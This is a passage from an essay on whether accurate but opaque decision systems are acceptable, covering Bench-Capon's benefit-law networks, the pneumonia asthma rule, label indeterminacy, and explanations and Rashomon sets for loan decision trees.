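The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Some treatments with a convincing rationale, on the other hand, have harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London adds that doctors constantly judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment, and that nobody else can inspect those judgments either. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because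 some patients' health will suffer if a hospital chooses a readable system over a more accurate opaque one.

London argues that a system needs more than a good test score. He wants regulators to approve it for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. He also wants developers to test it on several datasets and compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and hospitals to keep auditing it afterwards. He limits the argument to fields where causal knowledge is patchy. Structural engineers understand why bridges stand up, so we can reasonably expect them to explain a design.

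Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, attacks the demand for readable systems more generally. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want it as a means to other ends, such as well-founded beliefs or protection from discrimination. Once they say what they want, they may be able to achieve it without making the system readable. A lender worried about discrimination, for instance, could compare refusal rates between groups and examine its training data.

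In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can see how the process works. They argue that a doctor can have good reason to believe an opaque system's output because experts have validated the system, it holds up when conditions vary, and similar methods have a record of success. But they also say that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. A doctor who reasonably believes that a patient has a 10% chance of surviving an operation still has to decide with the patient whether to operate.

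The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. In a clinical trial, researchers give a treatment to some people and withhold it from others, then compare what happens. The usual test of a learned rule compares its answers with the labels on past cases. It doesn't change how anyone is treated, so it can't show the effects of using the rule. London's forward-looking trials would show those effects, but lenders and courts seldom run anything like them.

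The second premise leaves out consent. A patient takes lithium for his own benefit and can normally refuse it, whereas a lender rejects an applicant for the lender's benefit, whatever the applicant thinks of the rule's test results. Evidence that a rule works on average gives the lender a reason to use it, but the applicant may still reasonably ask why it should be used on him.

### A benefit law that networks only partly learned

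A test score can also conceal what a system has failed to learn. To study this, Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Since he had written the law himself, he knew exactly which rule a network should learn. A claimant had to meet all six conditions:

- be of pensionable age, which was 60 for a woman and 65 for a man;
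- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years;
- be the patient's spouse;
- not be absent from the United Kingdom;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient.

The age and distance conditions were meant to be difficult, because the effect of one fact depends on another. A claimant's sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65, and a long journey counts for or against the claim depending on whether the patient is an inpatient or an outpatient.

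A program generated 2,400 training cases, each with twelve relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half the claimants were eligible. The program built the others to fail a particular eligibility condition, 200 for each of the six, and filled in their remaining facts at random. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the recorded facts and the answer). On 2,000 new cases, the networks were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time, respectively. He thought this accuracy might be acceptable even for a legal application.

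He then made up claimants who met every condition except perhaps the one on age, and varied their ages from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers awarded the benefit at almost any age. The network with three hidden layers, which was the least accurate, used age to some extent, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. None of the networks used the distance condition.

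They could do this and still score about 99% because most ineligible claimants failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon estimated the effect by assuming that a claimant who was built to fail one condition would also fail each of the others half the time. If a rule checks only $k$ of the six conditions, then out of 1,200 ineligible claimants it wrongly accepts about

$$1200 \times \frac{6-k}{6} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

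The fraction in the middle is the share of claimants generated to fail a condition that the rule ignores. The last term is the chance that such a claimant happens to pass every condition the rule checks. A rule that checks four conditions would make 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, so it would be almost 99% accurate while ignoring a third of the law. A rule that checks only three would still be about 97% accurate.

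When Bench-Capon used test cases in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition, the networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. He suspected that real claims would look more like these, because people seldom apply for a benefit unless they have some chance of getting it. If so, the original test consisted mostly of easy refusals that a benefits office would rarely see.

### Repairing the fault with different training data

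Bench-Capon retrained his networks on cases in which each ineligible claimant failed only one condition. The networks with one and two hidden layers still scored about 99% on the original test and now scored about 98% on the harder one. They had also learned that men qualify five years later than women, but their age thresholds were 50 for men and 45 for women, both fifteen years too low. The third network never scored much above 80%.

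Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and averaged the results over fifty runs. They also tried a training set of 50,000 cases, in case Bench-Capon's networks had simply seen too few. To examine one condition at a time, they built an age test and a distance test in which the claimants met all the other conditions. These are the percentages of correct answers from the network with one hidden layer:

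| Training cases | Conditions failed by each ineligible claimant in training | Original type of test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | One or more | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 | Exactly one | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 | One or more | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 | Exactly one | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

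A network that accepted everybody would score 50% on the distance test, so the 50.05% in the first row means the network had learned almost nothing about distance. Training it on twenty times as many cases of the same type helped only modestly. Changing the type of case helped much more, and the network learned more about both conditions from 2,400 single-failure cases than from 50,000 of the original type. With 50,000 single-failure cases, the fault had almost disappeared.

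At both sizes, however, the repaired network did slightly worse on the original type of test. Anyone who chose between the networks by that score would have picked the one that had learned the law less well. Bench-Capon had already warned that the best-performing network might not have the soundest rationale, meaning the rule that could justify its decisions.

The same researchers found a similar problem with a real law, the part of the Dutch civil code that sets out when a person must repair damage. They reduced it to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about a third of the possible cases, scored between 98% and 99% on an ordinary test. But the law imposes a duty only if the act can be attributed to the person. In test cases where only this requirement was unmet, the correct output was 0, and the network with three hidden layers gave 0.875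 on average, so the requirement had little effect on its output. When the training data covered every possible case, the networks made almost no mistakes, but Steging and colleagues point out that a lookup table would then do just as well.

A later experiment, reported in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023), used the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers generated cases from a model of the law that legal experts had drawn up, with 32 facts bearing on five issues. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled so that 100 means perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. The network scored 99.49 overall, but 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complicated issues. Training cases that failed on a single issue raised these two scores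 to 98.34 and 99.08, and this time also raised the overall score. The method helped most when there were few training cases, but its advantage disappeared once the researchers had corrupted about 30 to 40% of the recorded facts.

All these experiments used small networks, artificial cases and a law that was already written down. They show that a network can ignore a condition and still score 99%, but not how often deployed systems do this.

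### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. Another program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

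*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) describes the case behind Zerilli's example. Patients with asthma did well because they usually went straight to intensive care, and the researchers assumed that the network had learned to link asthma with good outcomes. They could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what other misleading patterns the network had learned, so they decided against using it on patients. Caruana's team later built readable models in which doctors could see and edit the effect of asthma.

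Unlike the networks that ignored part of the benefit law, this one had not missed anything in the data. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, because those patients also received intensive care. London therefore denies that the case shows a need for readable models. He says the system correctly predicted who would die under standard care and could have helped find patients who needed more. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could do without treatment, which it had never been tested on. He also warns that readable models can encourage this mistake, because people who understand a pattern may think they can act on it.

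He explains the problem well, but the trials he recommends can harm patients. If nobody had seen the rule, a trial would have revealed the problem by sending asthmatic patients home and recording how many deteriorated or died. A doctor who read the rule could object before any patient was put at risk.

### Better tests or readable rules

Work by Bench-Capon and his successors gives defenders of opaque systems some support. These researchers found what the networks had missed by testing them on carefully chosen cases, and fixed most of it by changing the training data. Steging and colleagues recommend the same procedure for any learned system, whether or not anyone can read it. Defenders can argue that if a fault doesn't show up in a single test score, the remedy is to run better tests.

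But someone has to know what to test. Bench-Capon built the age test because he had written the age condition. The network's raw weights gave no sign that a claimant's sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant facts. He concluded that people can assess a rationale only against independent knowledge of the field. That knowledge is much easier to find for a benefit with six statutory conditions than for bail or lending, where institutions often turn to machine learning because they have no complete list of conditions.

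Readable rules do not remove this difficulty. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) describes how other researchers tested programs that learn explicit rules on the benefit data. One program, HeRo, produced a highly accurate set of rules that did not include contributions. Another searched for associations between facts and had trouble with the distance condition, even after researchers had removed the irrelevant facts and used the law to group claimants by age. A third program did better because an expert explained why it had got certain cases wrong. After six explanations, its only flaw was a slightly inaccurate distance.

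HeRo's rules were therefore incomplete in much the same way as the networks. But a welfare lawyer who read the rules could notice that contributions were missing, without first suspecting it and designing a test. A reader can also find things nobody would have thought to look for, such as the asthma rule or the question about a defaulter's address.

Tools that report which facts influenced a network only partly close this gap. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, tried two widely used ones, SHAP and LIME, and found that a highly accurate network could respond to the relevant facts and still have an unsound rationale. For example, a network may use age but set the threshold fifteen years too low.

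### When nobody can check the label

Better testing requires known correct answers, and some decisions make those answers impossible to learn. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they do not expect to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether he would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines systems that use such records to predict recovery, and compares ways of filling in the missing answers. Even plausible ways of doing this can lead to materially different predictions for the same patients.

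Self-fulfilling predictions also make accuracy scores hard to trust. Suppose a system predicts that a hundred patients won't recover, and their doctors believe it and withdraw treatment. All the patients die, so the hospital's records show a hundred correct predictions, even if forty of the patients could have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines how to evaluate a predicted chance of recovery when the outcome can no longer be observed. It uses experts' assessments of what would have happened, so the system's score depends partly on human judgment.

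Court decisions raise a related problem because courts can disagree. Most judgments of the European Court of Human Rights come from a Chamber of seven judges. A few cases reach the Grand Chamber, which has seventeen judges and may decide differently. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, took 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases about the right to a fair trial, and trained a language model to predict from the facts whether that right had been violated. They treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as correct and tried nine ways of labelling the Chamber cases or leaving them out.

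For example, the researchers could label each case with the Chamber's verdict, as a violation if even one judge had voted for one, or as no violation if even one had voted against. When they used the verdicts, as researchers in this field usually do, the model scored 14.43 on later Chamber cases and −4.67 on Grand Chamber cases, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect agreement. When they trained only on Grand Chamber cases, weighted to correct for how unusual those cases are, the scores were 1.23 and 23.11. Which model looks better depends on which court's answers are taken to be right. All these scores are poor, and the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases, so the ranking might change with a larger test, but a larger test would not settle which court should supply the labels.

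Accuracy also does not show whether a system can give good legal reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), researchers asked large language models, which are trained on text and can write a reasoned judgment, to assess human rights cases in three settings. Always answering "violation" would have agreed with the court 77% of the time. The models had exactly this accuracy in two settings and got one more case right in the third, yet the quality of their written reasoning differed markedly between settings. The graders, who included senior law students, marked the reasons that the models wrote down, which need not be the reasons that produced the answers. Good marks would therefore not show that a model had given its actual reasons, as a justification must.

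The difficulty is greatest when the label is itself a moral judgment. Suppose a hospital asks a hundred people which of two patients should get a kidney. Sixty choose the younger patient, and forty choose the one who has waited longer. A rule that always favours the younger patient is 100% accurate if the label is the majority's choice, and 60% accurate if each person's answer counts separately. The hospital cannot learn from either figure whether the sixty are right. Asking a thousand people would give it a better estimate of public opinion, but no further evidence about what it owes the patient who has waited longer.

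The defenders can fairly reply that a readable rule would not settle this either. "Give the kidney to the younger patient" is a clear rule, and people still disagree about it. But if they can read the rule, the older patient knows what to argue against and the hospital knows what it has to defend. If the same preference is hidden among a network's thousands of weights, the hospital might keep citing the network's accuracy without noticing that it has taken a side in that disagreement.

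### The charge of a double standard

Judges and loan officers are opaque too, so it may seem unfair to expect more of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make this case in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They review evidence that people often cannot say accurately why they decided as they did, and suggest that people make these demands of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent humans are. They would hold machines to the standard that Zerilli applied to the council's ban on tall buildings, and think that some proposals for regulation demand more than is necessary or helpful.

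Even if they are right, accuracy is not enough to justify a decision. Under their standard, the lender need not explain every weight in a network but must still give reasons. No court would accept a judge who refused to give reasons and said instead that 95% of her past decisions had turned out well. Equal treatment would require the machine's operator to give reasons, as judges are already expected to.

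Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, argue that a double standard is justified in certain situations, which call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They apply this to automated transport. After a self-driving car crashes, an investigator might learn that it braked late because it "believed" the road was clear. If a human driver gave this reason, we would know roughly what had happened, since we all sometimes fail to see things. With the car, engineers would still need to find out which part of the system failed and what would make it fail again, because every car with the same software may have the same fault.

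The number of people affected matters for loans and bail as well. One judge may be harsh, but other defendants in the city may get a more lenient one. If every court uses the same learned rule, any bad pattern in it affects every defendant. A machine can also make mistakes no experienced human would make, such as classifying pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk.

On the other hand, a copied rule is easier to study than a judge. Researchers can run it on thousands of invented cases, changing one fact at a time, while a judge would get tired and might guess what the researchers were looking for. This is an important advantage, but it doesn't help a defendant much if the company that owns the rule won't let anyone test it.

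### What people choose when accuracy and interpretability conflict

*Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo, Celis and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People liked interpretable systems, and thought interpretability mattered more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But if they had to give up accuracy to get it, they prioritized accuracy in those same situations. Taken at face value, this suggests that people would accept an opaque system for allocating kidneys if it was more accurate.

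Two citizens' juries in Britain reached a more divided view. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making*, brought together two groups of 18 people for five days each. The jurors compared three systems that differed in accuracy and in how well their decisions could be explained, and voted on which to use in four situations. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they favoured accuracy. For screening job applicants and deciding which offenders should be offered a form of rehabilitation, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Those who wanted explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that they would make bias easier to find and correct.

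The juries were small, but unlike survey participants, their members had several days to hear evidence and argue with each other. Their distinction also makes sense, because a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant has to decide what to do next and may suspect that the employer turned her down for an improper reason.

People in both studies were told how accurate the systems were. This is reasonable for strokes, since doctors can usually establish whether a patient has had one. For kidneys, describing a system as accurate hides the disagreement about what a correct allocation would be. Someone who votes for the more accurate system may assume that it finds the patient who ought to get the organ, when it actually predicts how long each transplant will last. Neither study showed that hospitals and employers have to choose between accuracy and readability,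 since a readable model is not always less accurate.

### Matching the requirement to the system

If neither accuracy nor full readability is the right requirement in every case, the standard could vary with the system. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) propose one way to vary it in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*. They define an artificial moral agent as a program that makes moral decisions with some independence, such as one that predicts whether criminals will reoffend or one that chooses treatments for patients. They treat every such decision as potentially high-stakes, so they hold that all these systems need some form of interpretability.

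They arrange the options in a loose order. At the bottom is an opaque model with no explanation, followed by an opaque model that a second method explains afterwards. Above these come the two properties that they take from Lipton, algorithmic transparency and decomposability. For algorithmic transparency, they accept logical rules or statistical limits on what the system will do. Decomposability means that every major decision comes with an intuitive account of its steps. Their main recommendations are:

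| System | Minimum level of interpretability |
|---|---|
| Opaque system for a narrow, well-defined task | Explanations or patterns of decisions that are consistent across important groups of people |
| System with a single purpose | Guarantees about its behaviour |
| General-purpose system | The same guarantees, plus accounts of its reasoning for each task |
| System that serves several kinds of people | Explanations suited to each, such as technical ones for developers and plain text for users |

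They also distinguish systems that start from moral principles from those that learn morality entirely from examples. They advise against the second approach because such a system may learn improper principles and apply them in unfamiliar situations. The lender's tree was built this way, from past decisions alone. Their general rule is that a more capable system with more potential users needs a higher minimum. They admit that the evidence for this is limited and expect the levels to change.

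Requiring guarantees would help the lender's customers. A lender could promise that nobody will be refused because of a previous tenant's debts, and an auditor could check that promise without reading the whole model, as long as someone had thought to ask for that guarantee.

The levels are less convincing. Vijayaraghavan and Badea rank them by how difficult they are to build into a system, yet the tree grown from eight loan applications was easy to build, and every step in it is a question in English. It would reach their highest level and still refuse people because of where they live. They also link the minimum to a system's capability, which is a poor measure of what is at stake for each person. A rule that allocates kidneys by asking three questions has a single purpose and very little capability, but a patient it passes over may die waiting. That patient has as strong a claim to know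 why as anyone turned down by a more powerful system.

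## What reasons can a decision tree give?

If a three-question rule passes over a patient, the patient can at least read the questions. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think this kind of openness is a reason to prefer decision trees to neural networks when an algorithm takes over a social role. Their main example is a mortgage lender.

### The auditor and the mortgage applications

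A bank uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because it withholds applicants' race from the algorithm. Yet its approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. Someone then submits applications from ten real people whom a separate human panel considers equally qualified, and the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

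Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the bank uses a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why or even how this happens. If it uses a decision tree, an auditor may be able to see that the tree sorts applicants by address and penalizes those who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas. The address stands in for race, although race is not in the data.

The approval rates and the test with ten applicants had already shown that something was wrong, and neither required a readable model. The auditor's discovery also identifies the cause. The bank now knows what to remove, or what to defend if it believes that a former address is a fair guide to repayment. But the tree contains only the question about addresses, and the auditor needs to know the city to see that this question mostly affects black applicants.

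Dix had drawn a similar lesson from the address blacklist, writing that "such practices can only be held up to public scrutiny if they are explicit". He also mentioned utilities that demanded a deposit from new customers in certain postal areas.

The mortgage example shows that "only" is too strong, since people can attack a practice by measuring its effects. But they have to know which group to measure, and race is an obvious candidate. An explicit rule is most useful to people for whom nobody compiles approval rates, such as the scattered households harmed by the blacklist, which had nothing in common except a previous occupier's debts.

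It is less clear how long this advantage lasts as rules grow larger. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the institute where Yudkowsky works, quotes the mortgage passage but raises some doubts. A system with 200 logical rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the probabilities of various facts depend on one another) with 200 nodes. With 100,000 of each, the network could be easier to understand, because a user can at least look up the probability it gives to a particular fact. The post also asks how much of a system's transparency comes from the interface people use to inspect it.

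### Predictability and precedent

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want algorithms to be predictable to the people they govern. They compare this with *stare decisis*, the legal principle that judges should follow precedent whenever possible. They argue that binding the future to the past makes sense, even though technology keeps improving, because people need to know how courts will treat a contract before they sign it. They present predictability as a requirement for every algorithm with a social function, and do not claim that trees are more predictable than networks.

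Publishing a tree would help applicants, because anyone could work through tree A, the tree grown from the eight loan applications, before deciding whether to apply. An applicant would need permission to run a network. But the tree is a reliable guide only until the lender retrains it. The statistician Leo Breiman reported in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that he could remove a random 2 or 3% of the training cases and get a quite different tree with almost the same error on test cases. A lender that retrains every month could therefore change its policy without anyone having decided to, whereas a court that departs from precedent normally has to say so and give its reasons.

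Precedents can also leave a new case undecided. Two trees reproduced all eight of the lender's past decisions but gave different decisions for a ninth applicant. Lawyers deal with this by looking at why a court decided the earlier case as it did. The learning program can't do the same, because the lender's labels record only "approved" or "refused", not the reasons.

### Norms that need to change

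Christopher Santos-Lang took the opposite side in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), a revision of his 2002 paper. He favoured neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by random variation and selection. He argued that the norms of any age must be able to change, so building machines that satisfy today's norms perfectly would be a mistake. He also argued that criminals find people harder to manipulate than machines, partly because people do not follow norms perfectly. And he had come to think that we have no more reason to be pessimistic about the morality of learning machines than about that of our own children.

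He is right that norms need to change. Many American lenders used to discount a married woman's income, until Congress banned sex discrimination in lending in the 1970s. A decision tree or a neural network trained on those lenders' decisions would have carried on the practice. Either model stays the same until someone retrains it, and then it learns whatever the new labels contain. To change a norm, reformers also have to find out that an institution is following it, which is easier if they can read the rule. In Dix's account, that is how the address blacklist came under attack.

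Santos-Lang's later work also counts against tying change to opaque systems. *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* describes a program that trades on financial markets using explicit rules. One part of the program alters the rules at random. Another tests the old and new versions in simulated trading, and the program keeps whichever earns more. Someone could print and read the current rules at any moment, although the program never stops learning. Its goal of making a profit never changes. If a society came to think that certain profits were improper, somebody would have to change the goal, as they would if the program used a neural network.

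His point about manipulation is harder to answer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves want algorithms to resist it, and give the example of a luggage scanner that fails to recognise a pistol when a certain shape lies beside it. If a lender publishes tree A, an applicant at a blacklisted address can give his sister's address instead. But the small neural network for the same eight applicants makes identical decisions, so the same lie would work on it, though applicants would take longer to discover it. The choice of features matters more. If a rule uses arrears, an honest applicant can improve his chances by paying what he owes, and the lender should want him to know this.

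### Idle conditions in a path

A tree's openness doesn't guarantee good explanations of single decisions. Tree A refuses applicant R4 after three answers: he has a listed address, he is not in arrears, and he has no steady income. His listed address and lack of a steady income are enough for refusal, since the tree would also have refused him if he had been in arrears. If a clerk reads him the whole path, all three answers will seem to be reasons, and he might wonder why not being in arrears counted against him.

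A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about a case that fixes the rule's decision whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be dropped. In symbols, if $f$ is the rule and $x$ the case, a set of features $S$ fixes the decision when

$$f(y) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible case } y \text{ that has the same values as } x \text{ on } S.$$

It is a sufficient reason if no smaller set inside $S$ also does this. For some of the applicants in tree A, the paths and the sufficient reasons come apart:

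| Applicant | Path in tree A | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A1, approved | Listed address, no arrears, steady income | No arrears and steady income |
| R1, refused | Listed address, in arrears | Listed address and arrears |
| R3, refused | Listed address, in arrears | Listed address and arrears; or listed address and no steady income |
| R4, refused | Listed address, no arrears, no steady income | Listed address and no steady income |

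A1's path begins with her listed address, which did nothing to get her the loan. R3's path has the opposite problem, because it leaves out one of the reasons he was refused. If the clerk tells him that he was refused for having a listed address and being in arrears, he may pay off his debts and reapply. The lender will refuse him again because he has no steady income. If he had known both sufficient reasons, he would have realised that paying the arrears was not enough.

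A program can easily find a sufficient reason within a path. It removes one condition and checks whether the remaining ones could lead to a leaf with the opposite decision. If they could, it restores the condition; otherwise it leaves it out. It then tries the next condition. For R4, every reachable leaf is still a refusal when the no-arrears condition is removed, but removing either of the other conditions makes an approval possible.

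In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva grew trees from a wide range of public datasets with well-known learning programs, and found that most of the trees had paths with idle conditions. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), they found the same across different learning programs and in many trees that other people had published. They also proved that trees can avoid idle conditions only for a very restricted class of rules, and that for some rules there is no limit to how many idle conditions a path must contain.

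There is no limit to how many unnecessary conditions a path can contain. Suppose a lender has ten pairs of conditions and approves anyone who meets both conditions in at least one pair. Take any tree that expresses this rule, and imagine an applicant who meets the first condition tested in each pair and fails the second, except in the last pair to be completed, where he meets both. The tree cannot stop early, because he could still be approved or refused until the last test. His path therefore contains twenty conditions, of which two are sufficient for approval. With a hundred pairs, 198 of the 200 conditions would be unnecessary. Testing the conditions in a different order would only move the problem to another applicant.

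Izza and his colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be called interpretable if this means that their explanations are short. This is a fair criticism of reading out paths, but a weaker one of using trees, because the same researchers provide algorithms that remove the redundant conditions in negligible time. A lender could run one before the clerk speaks to the customer. The tree itself would stay the same, which supports MIRI's suspicion that transparency depends partly on the interface.

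The improved explanation still does not justify the refusal. R4 would learn that the lender refused him because of his address and his lack of a steady income. He would no longer be puzzled about the arrears, but he could still object that the debts on the address list belong to someone else.

### A rule that rewards arrears

The other tree that fits all eight applicants has a worse fault, and every line of it is easy to read. Call it tree B:

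- Is the applicant in arrears?
  - Yes: is the address on the defaulters' list?
    - Yes: refuse (R1, R2, R3).
    - No: approve (A2).
  - No: does the applicant have a steady income?
    - Yes: approve (A1, A3, A4).
    - No: refuse (R4).

If two loan applicants both have unlisted addresses and no steady income, and one is behind on an existing debt while the other has always paid on time, Tree B approves the one who is behind and refuses the other. If the refused applicant missed a payment and applied again, she would get the loan.

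A sensible lender might ask any of the questions in tree B, and no single path looks absurd. The fault appears only when someone compares two leaves on different branches. This takes a minute in a tree with four leaves, but an applicant who receives only her own path would probably never notice the fault.

The sufficient reason does expose it. Under tree B, her refusal depends on two facts, that she has no steady income and that she is not in arrears, and neither is enough alone. The same was true of the neighbour whom the lender refused in April, after it had switched trees. His lack of a steady income sounded like a respectable reason, but his good record was also part of the reason. The absence of arrears appeared in R4's path through tree A without affecting the result, but under tree B it helps to bring about the refusal.

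The tree has this fault because of a gap in the data. The only past applicant with an unlisted address and no steady income was A2, who was in arrears and got the loan. No such person without arrears had ever applied. The only past case at the leaf that refuses these people is R4, who had a listed address. Tree B extends his refusal to people without that disadvantage, who could include the poor but reliable applicant whom Dix was inclined to trust.

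### Choosing among rules that fit

Three yes-or-no features allow eight combinations, and the eight past applicants cover only six of them. A rule can treat the other two combinations either way and still match every label, so exactly four rules fit the data perfectly. Three of these can be written as trees with three questions. Besides trees A and B, there is one that starts with income. It refuses people with a steady income if they are in arrears, and people without one if their address is listed. The three trees differ only on the combinations that the lender has never seen:

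| Applicant | Tree A | Tree B | Tree starting with income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted address, no arrears, no steady income | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Unlisted address, in arrears, steady income | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The third tree is absurd in another way. If two applicants with unlisted addresses are both in arrears, it approves the one without a steady income and rejects the one who has a steady income.

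Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses to the same events tell very different stories about them. The *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given kind whose accuracy is close to the best. If $H$ is the kind of model, such as trees with at most three questions, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy that we are willing to accept, then

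$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\,h \in H : \text{accuracy}(h) \ge \text{best accuracy} - \varepsilon\,\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, all three trees are in the set. If the lender accepts one mismatch in eight, many more rules qualify. One is the bare blacklist, which refuses everybody with a listed address and whose only mismatch is A1. Another approves people who have a steady income and no arrears, and refuses everyone else. This rule does not use the address, and its only mismatch is A2.

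Accuracy cannot justify choosing one of the three trees over the others, because they all match the same labels. A lender could instead impose a principle, for example that paying her debts or having a steady income should never count against an applicant. Of the four rules that fit perfectly, only tree A satisfies this principle. The lender could give an applicant this reason for preferring tree A to tree B, unlike the higher information gain of the address question.

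But tree A begins with the blacklist. If the lender also refuses to use the address, no rule can match more than seven of the eight labels. Two rules match seven, and only one of them, which approves people with a steady income and no arrears, never penalises either of those traits. Adopting this rule means departing from the lender's past decision on A2. That may not be a mistake, because the label records only what a loan officer did, not whether A2 repaid.

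This rule also refuses Dix's poor applicant with the exemplary record. Unlike in tree B, his lack of a steady income is enough for the refusal, and his good record plays no part in it. He can argue that people who have managed on irregular earnings without missing a payment deserve credit. A rule based only on arrears would accept him, and would match six of the eight past decisions. The lender can compare how far the principle behind each rule departs from its past decisions, but it must still decide which principles to accept.

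Dix suggested building knowledge of this sort into learning systems by specifying which decision rules are ethically unacceptable, so that a program would search only the permissible ones. This would have excluded tree B before anyone applied for a loan.

He also described a way to settle doubtful cases one at a time. In his design for a database tool, Query by Browsing, a user marks the records she wants and the system tries to infer her rule. Suppose she marks the well-paid people in the accounts department, and the only other employees on her screen are low-paid cleaners. She may want only the well-paid people in accounts, or all well-paid employees. She can show which by marking a well-paid person from another department, provided she understands which rules the system can't distinguish.

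A lender could do the same with its competing trees. It would look for the kind of applicant they classify differently, ask a credit committee to decide the case, and record the committee's reasons, which the original labels lacked. This method works well with three features, but thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, and a committee could consider only a few of them.

Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas point out in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that a developer with several equally accurate models can choose among them on other grounds, such as fairness, without giving up accuracy. The developer then can't use accuracy to justify choosing a model that treats some group worse. Other researchers argue that large Rashomon sets tend to contain simple models. If they are right, many developers could also choose a readable rule.

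### How much do nearly equal models disagree?

The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. When they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are 99% accurate disagree on at most 2% of cases. Predictions of reoffending are often about 67% accurate, and two models with that accuracy could disagree on as many as 66% of cases.

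Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured the problem in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). They trained linear models on data about defendants whom the COMPAS system had scored. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. Across all the models within that margin, 44% of people had a prediction that depended on which model the developer chose. The second figure is larger because different models change the predictions of different people.

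There is also evidence about decision trees. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues trained them and other kinds of model many times on random resamples of the same data. For some people, the models split so evenly that the researchers considered the decision effectively arbitrary, because it depended on which cases happened to be in the sample. They proposed combining the models' votes and making no prediction when the vote was too close.

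*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Rui Xin, Chudi Zhong, Zhi Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lists every tree in the set if the trees are small enough, so developers no longer have to rely on random samples. A lender that used it could learn which applicants' decisions depend on the choice of tree, and could then no longer claim not to know that there were alternatives.

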